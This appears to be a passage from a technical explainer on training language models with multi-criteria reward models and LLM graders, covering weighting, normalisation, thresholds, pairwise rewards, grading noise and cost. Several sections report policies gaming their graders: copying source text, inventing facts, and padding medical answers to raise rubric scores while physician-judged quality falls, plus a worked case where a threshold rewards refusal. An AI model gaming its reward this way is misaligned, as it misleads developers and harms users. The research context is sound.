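Agreement rose partly because the team clarified difficult cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the instructions are unclear, and partly because it discarded about half of the annotations. It kept the three ratings that agreed most, removed unreliable annotators, and finally dropped prompts on which helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. The last filter raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791 but agreement on verbosity only from 0.536 to 0.548, so the final figures somewhat overstate agreement on helpfulness. People agreed less about verbosity even before that filter.

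The correlation of 0.943 means that helpfulness and correctness ratings shared about 89% of their variance. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that when nearly all answers are coherent, their helpfulness depends on factual accuracy. That is plausible, but the same people rated both attributes, so their overall impression of an answer may have influenced both ratings. The definitions also overlap, because correctness includes covering everything the prompt asked for.

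Verbosity barely correlates with helpfulness, which the team sees as a good sign that a reward model trained on the data won't learn to equate long answers with good ones. But verbosity could still matter. The correlation would also be near zero if very short and very long answers were both worse than medium-length ones, or if extra detail helped with some requests and hurt with others. In NVIDIA's later collection of comparisons, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators mentioned verbosity in 31.2% of their explanations for preferring a response, so they clearly cared about it.

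The verbosity scale is descriptive, and its middle value means only that a response is neither especially long nor especially short for the request. Whoever uses the ratings has to decide how much verbosity is best. Wang, Dong and colleagues made three different decisions. They had trained a scalar reward model with one output for each of the five attributes, and they ignored its verbosity score when they used it to train policies with PPO. When they tested the model on RewardBench, they searched for the weights that worked best there and arrived at −0.4 for verbosity. For SteerLM, which trains a policy to produce responses with requested attribute values, they requested a verbosity of 2. NVIDIA had requested 4 with the earlier *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, but the responses in that dataset were only about a third as long.

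### Three reward models that pulled against each other

Wu and colleagues had already shown in 2023 what happens when separate graders for such properties train the same policy. The policy answered questions using passages from Wikipedia, and it started from a small language model that the team had fine-tuned with SFT on 1,000 examples. Annotators marked errors in its answers, and the team used these marks to train three reward models, none of which wrote an assessment:

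- The relevance model classified each part of a sentence as free of irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, or not. It saw the question and the answer but not the passages, since the team judged that these errors don't depend on them.
- The factuality model classified each sentence as free of incorrect or unverifiable facts, or not. It saw the passages as well. In the terms used here, it graded groundedness.
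- The completeness model gave the whole answer one score for how much of the needed information it contained.

The relevance model's classifications were correct 69.6% of the time, and the factuality model's 77.8%. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model on people's overall preferences between answers, and it picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. They conclude that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a specific fault. The completeness and overall preference results are the most comparable, since both models chose between two answers. However, the completeness pairs came from an automatic procedure based on annotators' corrections, and such labels may be easier to predict.

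The team then trained the policy with PPO, first with all three models and then with each one left out in turn. The relevance and factuality columns show the share of text that the corresponding model classified as error-free.

| Reward models in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | – |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 76% longer |
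| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 23% shorter |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 8% shorter |

The policy copied large amounts of text from the passages when it was trained without the relevance model. When trained without the factuality model, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made up more. For example, one question was about the cost of raising the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia. The passage gave about $2 billion as the total cost of the disaster, including compensation, towing and scrapping, but the policy trained without the factuality model gave $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship. A grader that only searched for matching figures would have missed this error because the figure appears in the passage.

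The three reward models also conflicted when used together. During training, the relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose. Increasing the relevance model's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average answer length by about a third and raised relevance from 42.5% to 63.7%, but lowered factuality from 86.0% to 76.0%. Copying from a passage is an easy way to make supported claims, so a reward for groundedness can favour longer answers unless something else discourages them.

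### Why overlapping criteria count twice

A developer who grades several properties separately usually adds up the scores. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, write the total for a rubric of K criteria as

s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

where vₖ is 1 if an LLM judge finds that the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. If two criteria measure the same property, a response that has it earns both weights. In one of their cases, an answer about longer opening hours made a recommendation that satisfied three overlapping criteria. It outscored a more informative answer that explained both the benefits and the drawbacks.

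The attributes in *HelpSteer2* overlap. Repeating information makes a response less coherent, by the dataset's definition, and more verbose. With the weights from the RewardBench test, 0.45 for coherence and −0.4 for verbosity, a repeated paragraph that worsens both ratings by one point lowers the score by 0.85. In the PPO reward, helpfulness and correctness had weights of 0.65 and 0.8 out of a total of 1.9. People rated the two almost identically, so about three quarters of the weight went to nearly the same property.

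When scores are added, a high score on one criterion can also offset failure on another. Yang and colleagues describe a wrong answer to the question of France's capital that beats the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, the heading and the closing had equal weight, the wrong answer would score 2/3 and the plain correct answer 1/3. If correctness counted three times as much as each of the others, the scores would be 2/5 and 3/5. The earlier refusal might likewise score 1 for groundedness, 1 for conciseness and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 0.67. A useful answer with some padding and a few unsupported details might score 0.6 for groundedness, 0.5 for conciseness and 0.8 for helpfulness, an average of only 0.63.

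Yang and colleagues ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more for the prompt, then calculate weights from the answers. They report more accurate scores than with equal weights and better policies after reinforcement learning. The method seems better suited to minor criteria than to overlapping ones, because two overlapping criteria can be judged equally important and each keep a full weight. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses overlap by removing redundant criteria and reducing the influence of correlated ones.

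*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) argues against removing similar criteria. Its method has language models write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, and it deletes only exact duplicates. If several roles independently produce similar criteria, the repetition may indicate that the property matters. Using a model to merge them would also add another judgement with its own biases. However, the argument from repetition depends on the roles being independent, and roles played by the same language model probably share many of its habits, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between different people.

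### One overall grade or several

Many graders receive a list of criteria but return a single grade. Mahan and colleagues' prompt for generative graders lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and asks which of two responses is better. It also includes an instruction not to let length influence the choice, which is hard to reconcile with rewarding detail. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) used gpt-oss-20b to assign one grade from 0 to 10 during GRPO training. The paper calls this grader a generative reward model, but it appears to be a prompted LLM judge. Its prompt defines helpfulness partly by whether a response "directly answers the question" and relevance partly by whether it "addresses the actual query".

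The main argument against a single grade is that nobody knows how the grader weighed the criteria. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked LLM judges for an overall preference and separate ones on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models compared, the overall score correlated perfectly with style and only weakly with conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because better models may also write in a better style. Still, listing conciseness in that prompt would have given a developer little reason to expect the trained model to write concisely.

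Another check is to measure how well a judge's own scores on the criteria predict its overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier results in which these scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts evidently depended mostly on something other than its stated scores.

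With separate grades, a developer can see such problems and change the weights without collecting new labels. The policy that Wu and colleagues trained with three reward models also did slightly better than one trained on overall preferences. Annotators preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. However, two of the three models gave rewards within the answer instead of only at the end, which may account for some of the gain.

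When a grader scores several criteria, one overall impression may influence every score. This is called the halo effect, and psychologists first documented it in human raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 2,377 student essays and found that scores produced in a single call reflected a common impression. Using a separate call for each dimension halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the LLM judges showed a stronger halo effect than trained human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main tests to avoid this effect. The benefit probably varies between judges, because *Multi-Crit* (2025) found that judging all the criteria in one pass affected four multimodal models unevenly.

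Breaking a standard into parts can also fail to improve grading. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), presenting a rubric as a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement among LLM judges, from 0.577 to 0.556 on a set of summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on health questions. A fuller procedure for clarifying rubrics could increase agreement among the judges, but it didn't increase their agreement with people.

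The best argument for an overall grade is that the importance of each criterion depends on the others and on the request. An extra paragraph that would improve a tutorial is a fault in a yes-or-no answer. A fixed weighted sum uses the same weights for both, whereas a person comparing two complete answers makes the trade-off case by case. An overall preference records that person's decision, but not the reasons for it.

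The choice also depends on how well a judge can apply a criterion on its own. A judge can check groundedness against a source, but grading brevity means deciding what the reader needs. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared LLM judges with people on 24 explanations of software failures. The LLM judges and the people agreed on 74 to 88% of labels for the criteria about causes and remedies, but on only about 58% for brevity, where the human raters were never unanimous. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested whether LLM judges follow a rubric's wording or their prior assumptions about what high and low numbers mean. On a set of summaries, six of seven judges did worst on coherence or relevance and best on consistency with the source article. The seventh, GPT-5.4, did worst on consistency.

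It therefore seems reasonable to grade groundedness separately and to judge conciseness together with helpfulness, because judging helpfulness requires the grader to consider what the user needed. A separate conciseness score is still useful for monitoring.

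## From a grade for each response to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning uses one number per response, so a developer who grades several criteria has to combine the grades before the policy can learn from them. An invented example shows the arithmetic. A user supplies a shop's returns rules, which give customers 30 days to return an item with its receipt, and asks how long they have to return a lamp. The policy writes four answers:

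- The short answer gives the correct rule in one sentence.
- The padded answer gives the rule and a useful detail about where to take the lamp, along with a lot of text the user didn't ask for.
- The inventive answer gives the rule and adds that faulty items have 60 days, an exception that appears nowhere in the rules.
- The refusal says that it can't help.

### One training step

The grader reads the user's prompt, including the shop's rules, together with one answer. It writes an assessment and then scores the answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness (H), conciseness (C), verbosity (V, where higher means wordier) and groundedness (G). A program extracts the scores and combines them with weights that the developer has chosen:

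R = 0.4H + 0.2C − 0.2V + 0.4G

GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average to get the advantages. The last two columns show the same group if the grader misses the invented exception and gives that answer 5 for groundedness.

| Answer | H, C, V, G | Reward | Advantage | Reward after the miss | Advantage after the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4, 5, 1, 5 | 4.4 | +1.52 | 4.4 | +0.96 |
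| Padded | 5, 2, 4, 5 | 3.6 | +0.17 | 3.6 | −0.58 |
| Inventive | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 2.8 | −1.18 | 4.4 | +0.96 |
| Refusal | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 3.2 | −0.51 | 3.2 | −1.35 |

With correct grades, training makes the short answer much more likely and the inventive one much less likely. After the grader's mistake, training encourages both equally. The mistake also makes the padded answer less likely, although that answer is accurate and its own grades haven't changed. This happens because the group's average has risen from 3.5 to 3.9, which is above the padded answer's grade.

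A real training step covers many prompts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* used 128 prompts with 16 responses each, or 2,048 graded responses per model update.

### How one grade reaches every token

As explained earlier, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write the contribution of one response to the quantity that training maximises as

(1/T) · Σ min( ρₜA, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

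T is the number of tokens, A is the response's advantage, and ρₜ is the current policy's probability for token t divided by the token's probability when the response was sampled. The clip function keeps ρₜ within a narrow band around 1. If ε is 0.2 and A is positive, raising a token's probability by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. Clipping matters when an algorithm makes several updates from the same batch. *Nemotron 3 Nano* makes one update per batch, so ρₜ is about 1 and clipping has little effect.

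In the lamp example, every token of the inventive answer has an advantage of −1.18, including those in the correct statement about 30 days. The policy can still learn which part was wrong because other answers share the correct part. The 30-day rule appears in three answers, whose advantages add up to 1.52 + 0.17 − 1.18 = +0.51, while the 60-day exception appears only in the inventive answer, so its total is −1.18. This sum ignores differences in length and context, but it shows why GRPO needs several varied answers to each prompt. If all four answers had contained the same invention, comparing them would not have made the policy less likely to repeat it.

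The same limit applies to criteria. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that GRPO receives only the combined score, with no separate gradient for each criterion. A lower groundedness score reduces the reward by a known amount, but the update doesn't identify groundedness as the reason.

The grader's written assessment usually plays no part in the update either. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), an LLM judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and a short justification for each criterion, but the reward formula uses only the verdicts. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) writes its reasoning and then gives no credit, half credit or full credit. Its structured output helps developers review the rewards, but the reasoning never reaches the policy. An assessment that names the invented exception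 therefore has the same effect on the policy as a 1 for groundedness with no explanation.

### A weighted sum or separate normalisation

A criterion's influence on the advantages depends on both its weight in the sum and how much its scores vary within the group. In the lamp example, groundedness has a weight of 0.4, but after the grader's mistake all four answers score 5 on it, so it has no effect on the advantages.

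GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) gives every criterion the same spread. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation separately for each criterion, then takes the weighted sum of those normalized scores. Finally, it rescales the totals across the whole batch.

Liu and colleagues developed GDPO because GRPO discards information when it normalises a sum of rewards. Suppose a program checks two properties and awards a point for each. One pair of responses scores 0 and 1, and another scores 0 and 2. GRPO gives both pairs the same advantages, although the better response in the second pair passed both checks. GDPO makes the advantages in the second pair twice as large as those in the first.

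In the lamp example, separate normalisation changes more than just the size of the advantages. The second column below shows GDPO's totals, rescaled to the same spread as the first column so that the two can be compared. The third column uses a minimum score, which the next part explains.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Each criterion normalised | Groundedness of at least 4 required |
|---|---|---|---|
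| Short | +1.52 | +1.65 | +1.00 |
| Padded | +0.17 | −0.31 | +0.46 |
| Inventive | −1.18 | −1.04 | −1.66 |
| Refusal | −0.51 | −0.30 | +0.20 |

The padded answer falls to about the level of the refusal. Conciseness and verbosity scores varied less in this group than helpfulness and groundedness scores, so equalising the spreads gives conciseness and verbosity more influence. Both criteria penalise padding, so the answer is marked down twice for the same fault.

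Liu and colleagues tested the method with rewards that programs computed, such as whether a call to a software tool had the right format and arguments. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy over five training runs on a tool-calling benchmark rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and the average share of correctly formatted calls rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they simply left out the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the required format.

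A generative grader makes noisier judgements than such programs, and separate normalisation can enlarge the noise. Suppose all four answers are fully grounded, but the grader gives one of them a 4 by chance. The scores 5, 5, 5 and 4 give that answer a normalised groundedness of −1.73. The inventive answer gets the same value from the scores 5, 5, 1 and 5, so normalisation penalises a one-point grading error as heavily as a made-up rule.

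Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found a related problem when they tried to equalise the influence of criteria. Their LLM judge answered yes or no to each criterion, and the score was the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They defined a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score for responses that truly satisfy it and for responses that don't. Gains varied widely, so criteria with equal weights had unequal influence.

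Fan and colleagues tried rescaling each criterion so that all the gains were equal, and the results got worse, even though they used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. On one dataset, the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened because rescaling also changes the size of the errors. If two criteria have gains of 20 and 2 and typical errors of 1 point, dividing by the gains leaves errors of 0.05 and 0.5, so the criterion with the smallest gain becomes the noisiest part of the reward.

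Their alternative leaves the gains unequal but limits extreme scores so that no single score can dominate the total. It divides all the scores in a group into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. Clipping the scores this way raised the share of perfectly ranked groups to 77.2%. They also used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on writing tasks, three times with the raw scores as rewards and three times with the clipped ones. The model's mean score on WritingBench, a writing test graded by a separate critic model, rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with the raw scores and 52.2 with the clipped ones.

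Fan and colleagues did not test GDPO, and equalising gains differs slightly from equalising spreads. The two papers are compatible if separate normalisation helps when scores are accurate and hurts when they are noisy. Separate normalisation would then suit a format check but be risky for a generative grader's conciseness score.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) guards against this by computing an advantage for a criterion only if the criterion's measured reliability is at least 0.8, at least six responses have valid scores, and the standard deviation of the scores exceeds 5% of the scale, which is 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven scores of 5 and one accidental 4 would pass the last test with a standard deviation of 0.33, so the safeguard depends mostly on the reliability requirement.

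Normalising within a group can also hide a shared failure. *Robust Rubric Rewards* warns that if every response fails an essential criterion, the rescaling could give the best of them full credit. A similar concern applies to *MatrixReward* (2026), which scores a response by how close it comes to an ideal profile made up of the group's best value on each criterion. If every response does poorly on a criterion, the ideal value for that criterion is also low.

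### Requiring a minimum score

A minimum score keeps good scores on easy criteria from making up for a bad score on an important one. Liu and colleagues describe a rule in which one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold. In the lamp example, a developer could count helpfulness, conciseness and verbosity only if groundedness is at least 4. The inventive answer's reward then drops from 2.8 to 0.4, which comes from groundedness alone.

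The rule has the unwelcome side effect of training the model to refuse more often. The inventive answer lowers the group's average so much that the refusal is above average, with an advantage of +0.20. A developer could prevent this by also requiring a helpfulness of at least 3. The refusal's reward would then be 0.4 as well, and the advantages would be +1.21 for the short answer, +0.77 for the padded one and −0.99 for each of the others.

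Liu and colleagues tested a minimum on mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying short was much easier than being correct. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers:

| Training with GDPO | Accuracy on AIME problems | Responses over the limit |
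|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Length reward for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward only for correct short answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The condition improved accuracy but also led to more long responses, a trade-off that a developer who values correctness would want.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied the same problem with an LLM judge and medical questions. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on weighted rubrics. After training, the model's score on the detailed criteria written for each test question rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of criteria from physicians, which check whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model produced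 about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

The team looked for the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers and regrading them. Naming one more specific item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore raise its reward more by adding easy items than by getting the difficult decision right.

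Their remedy puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group has two easy criteria that the policy meets 90% of the time and a hard one that it meets 20% of the time, independently of each other. If the reward is the average of the three criteria, improving any of them by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 / 3 ≈ 0.033 to the expected reward. Under the grouped rule, the same improvement adds more for the hard criterion (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081) than for an easy one (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018).

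Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed ones, beating the weighted sum on both but falling far below the untrained model's 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. The LLM judge that gave these scores was different from the one used in training, and no clinicians checked the answers.

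Minimum scores also make the reward more sensitive to the grader's errors near the threshold. If the grader mistakenly gives the short lamp answer a 3 for groundedness, the weighted sum falls from 4.4 to 3.6, but the reward with a minimum falls to 1.2. If the grader misses the invented exception, the inventive answer meets the minimum and keeps its full reward of 4.4.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

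Many generative reward models compare two responses, while GRPO needs a reward for each one. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses would take 120 comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reduces this to 16 by arranging the responses in a circle and comparing each with the next, including the last with the first. Each response appears in two comparisons, listed first in one and second in the other, which reduces the effect of any preference for a position.

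For each pair, the Nano grader gives two helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 and a ranking from 1 to 6, as described earlier. If the helpfulness scores differ, the program uses them directly. If they are equal, it adds 3.5 minus the ranking to the first response's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. The reward is the average of a response's two scores. An invented set of verdicts on the four lamp answers shows the procedure:

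| Listed first | Listed second | Helpfulness scores | Ranking | Scores after the tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Padded | 5 and 4 | 3 | 5 and 4 |
| Padded | Inventive | 4 and 4 | 2 | 5.5 and 2.5 |
| Inventive | Refusal | 3 and 1 | 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Refusal | Short | 1 and 5 | 6 | 1 and 5 |

The rewards are 5 for the short answer, 4.75 for the padded one, 2.75 for the inventive one and 1 for the refusal. Oddly, the tie rule separates two tied answers by three points when the ranking is 2, whereas a pair that the grader scored 5 and 4 stays one point apart. The padded answer lost to the short one but ends up only 0.25 points behind it because of its tie with the inventive answer. With only two comparisons per response, such results depend on which responses happen to be neighbours.

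Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that a generative grader should rank responses rather than give them absolute scores. The usual alternative bases the reward on the probability that a response beats a reference answer. When a grader reasons before its verdict, the reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the final probability is close to 0 or 1. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found the same problem when they trained a grader to judge single responses, with only 11.7% of its probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. Two good responses of different quality can then get nearly the same reward.

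They propose two ways to build a reward from verdicts:

- In self-competitive ranking, the grader compares every pair of responses in the group, and a response earns 0.1 for each one it beats.
- In anchor-guided ranking, the grader compares each response with a fixed set of answers from a reference model, called anchors, and the response earns 0.1 for each anchor it beats.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained generative graders with 3 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, including its human comments, and trained scalar models on the same preferences without the comments. They then used these models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, with eight responses per prompt and eight anchors. The table shows the results with the larger graders for a policy that reasons before it answers. The comparison counts follow from the paper's formulas.

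| Source of the reward | Comparisons per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning (SFT only) | – | 27.4% | 6.4% | – |
| Scalar reward model | – | 33.2% | 7.4% | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of the verdict | 8 | 35.8% | 7.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins within the group | 28 | 38.7% | 9.0% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors | 64 | 39.4% | 11.0% | 10.6 hours |
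| Wins against anchors, 8 votes each | 512 | 41.3% | 11.2% | 11.8 hours |

The percentages are win rates against answers from an older GPT-4 model, with LLM judges choosing the winners. Part of the gain could come from querying the grader more often. To test this, the team gave the probability method as many queries as the ranking methods, using the smaller graders. That method reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for wins within the group and 35.8% for anchors. The way verdicts are converted into a reward therefore seems to matter, although the tables don't show the spread across repeated training runs.

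The paper claims that win counts also capture how much better one response is than another. This is doubtful for comparisons within a group. If the verdicts form a consistent order, eight responses always earn 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, whether the best one is far ahead or barely ahead. Anchors can show the difference, because two similar responses may beat the same number of them. They also keep the standard fixed while the policy improves. But once the policy beats nearly every anchor, its responses tie and it stops learning, so a developer would need stronger anchors.

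### What the grader reads

A reasoning model produces long reasoning before its final answer. In both *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *RRC*, the grader reads the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning. The update still applies the advantage to the reasoning tokens, because the policy generated them too. Reasoning that tends to precede good answers therefore becomes more likely, whatever it contains.

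Grading takes less compute when the grader doesn't read the reasoning, and the grader can't reward an answer because the reasoning behind it sounds convincing. But then nothing checks the reasoning directly. The Nano team saw responses grow rapidly during this training, mostly in the reasoning, and added a reward adjustment for length.

### Noise in the grades

Because a generative grader samples its text, its scores vary between runs. Suppose the errors in the four scores for a lamp answer are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of about half a point. The reward then has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The rewards for the padded answer and the refusal differ by 0.4, so the grader puts them in the wrong order about 19% of the time. Averaging four gradings of each answer halves the standard deviation and reduces this to about 4%.

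Using several criteria has a similar effect. *Rubric-Grounded RL* shows that independent errors average out across a rubric with equal weights, so a longer rubric gives a steadier total. But the halo effect can make the errors correlated. If a good impression moved all four scores half a point in the favourable direction, the reward would rise by 0.6, about as much as the spread of the whole group.

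Wang, Zhu and colleagues reduce noise in comparisons by majority vote. With the smaller graders, eight votes per pair raised the result on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.4% to 37.8%. They also randomize which response the grader sees first, to counter a preference for one position.

Verdicts can also contradict each other. Suppose the grader prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each response has one win, so all three would get the same reward and the policy would learn nothing. The team resolves such cycles by accepting the most lopsided verdicts first. A beats B and B beats C, so A ranks above C despite the 5-to-3 vote. The order A, B, C goes against 8 of the 24 votes, fewer than any other order. Without this correction, the AlpacaEval 2 result was 0.6 points lower with the smaller graders and 1.9 points lower with the larger ones.

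Repeated grading helps only with errors that vary from one grading to the next. If the grader overlooks the invented exception every time, combining a thousand grades still gives the wrong score. Random errors mostly slow learning down, because they push the policy in different directions on different prompts, whereas an error that always favours the same kind of answer pushes it in one direction throughout training.

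### The cost of grading

Scoring a response with a program takes very little compute, but a generative grader may write several paragraphs for each verdict. With 128 prompts and 16 responses to each, comparing every pair of responses to the same prompt would take 15,360 grader calls per training step. The circular method reduces this to 2,048, but each call still goes to a grader far larger than the policy being trained.

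For the final stage of Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA lists 72 machines with 576 GPUs. Of these machines, 32 generate the policy's responses, and another eight host the software that runs the training tasks and computes rewards. The grader probably runs on those eight, which would mean it uses about a ninth of the hardware.

Grading each criterion in a separate call multiplies the number of calls. Grading the four lamp answers on four criteria would take 16 calls instead of four. In the writing experiment, Fan and colleagues used rubrics with 31 or 32 criteria and eight responses per prompt, which required about 250 judgements per prompt. This was practical because each judgement needed only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", not a written assessment.

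The training times in *RRC* suggest that extra comparisons can add fairly little training time when many copies of the grader run in parallel. The team hosted eight copies on eight GPUs and overlapped grading with the updates to the policy. But the times are hard to reconcile with the number of calls. The paper presents anchors as the method that needs less computation, but by its formulas they save comparisons only when there are fewer than half as many anchors as responses. With eight of each, they need 64 comparisons instead of 28, yet training took 2.6 hours less. Generating the anchors in advance doesn't explain this, since the grader still has to compare every new response with them.

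More grading also brings diminishing gains. Adding votes or anchors improved the policy at first, but 8 or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. The team suspects that so many answers from one reference model are too similar to add information.

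## Reinforcement learning with a grader compared with supervised fine-tuning alone

Grading thousands of responses for every update takes far more compute than training on a fixed set of examples. The extra compute is justified only if the policy learns something from the grades that it would not learn from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A few experiments have compared the two methods, and reinforcement learning did better in most of them. But the most direct comparison used a prompted LLM judge, not a trained generative reward model, and several of the SFT baselines could have been stronger.

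### What each method can teach

For the earlier question about returning a lamp, SFT can train on an answer written by an expert or on the best of the policy's own four answers, as chosen by the grader. The table shows the weight each answer gets under these two methods and under GRPO, using the correct grades from the earlier example.

| Answer | SFT on the expert's answer | SFT on the best-graded answer | GRPO |
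|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 1 | – | – |
| Short | 0 | 1 | +1.52 |
| Padded | 0 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Inventive | 0 | 0 | −1.18 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | −0.51 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy on the expert's answer and doesn't use the policy's own answers, including the one with the invented 60-day exception. The exception may still become rarer, because probabilities add up to 1 and making the expert's answer more probable leaves less for the others. GRPO directly lowers the probability of the answer with the invented exception.

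SFT also gives the policy no practice at continuing from its own text. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, point out that during SFT the model always predicts the next token from the correct earlier tokens. When it answers a user, it must continue from what it has already written, including any errors.

Reinforcement learning has a different weakness because it can only strengthen answers that the policy already produces. A group of 16 samples will contain a particular good answer only 1.6% of the time if the policy writes it once in a thousand attempts, compared with 81% if the policy writes it once in ten. In supervised fine-tuning, an expert's example supplies the rare answer immediately.

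### Data, cost, stability and variety

A grader may need only judgements rather than the complete answers that SFT needs. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained models to write the kind of question that a peer reviewer asks about a research paper. They used 13,200 human questions for SFT, but annotated only 572 pairs of a question and a paper for the reward model, which took less than 30 minutes to train on one GPU. The reward model agreed with the human labels only 72% of the time. Reinforcement learning used the papers as prompts.

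Reinforcement learning needs much more computation than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One pass of SFT over 3,500 prompts trains on 3,500 example answers. A pass of reinforcement learning over the same prompts, with 16 responses per prompt, generates 56,000 answers, grades them and trains on them.

Reinforcement learning with a grader is also harder to keep stable than supervised fine-tuning, because the training data change with the policy. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Nano* that reinforcement learning on one kind of task at a time often permanently damaged the model's performance on others, and that training on all the tasks together gave steady gains. When NVIDIA sampled tasks at random, the model improved mostly on the easier ones, so the team raised the difficulty gradually.

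The methods affect the variety of answers differently. Suppose half of the SFT examples explain a term with a definition and half with an illustration. The loss is lowest when the policy does each half the time. Reinforcement learning favours whichever the grader scores higher. With the KL penalty from the first section, the policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to

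π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model uses definitions and illustrations equally often, and the grader gives them 4.0 and 4.2, a β of 0.1 makes illustrations e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as definitions. The policy then uses them 88% of the time. Without a penalty, the best policy uses nothing else, even though a difference of 0.2 may be only a quirk of the grader. This probably helps explain why one policy in the creative-writing experiment began nearly all its stories with the same line. SFT can reduce variety too, for example if a single model wrote all the examples in the same style.

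### Comparisons on open-ended tasks

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote grading rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. The judge gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10, but the team varied what it saw:

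| Training method | What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | – | 20.4% |
| GRPO | Nothing | 23.9% |
| GRPO | A reference answer | 31.7% |
| GRPO | A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| GRPO | A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| GRPO | A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

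The best rubric version beat SFT by 15.5 points. Replacing SFT with GRPO and an unguided judge accounted for only 3.5 of those points. The other 12 came from giving the judge a description of what a good answer to each question should contain.

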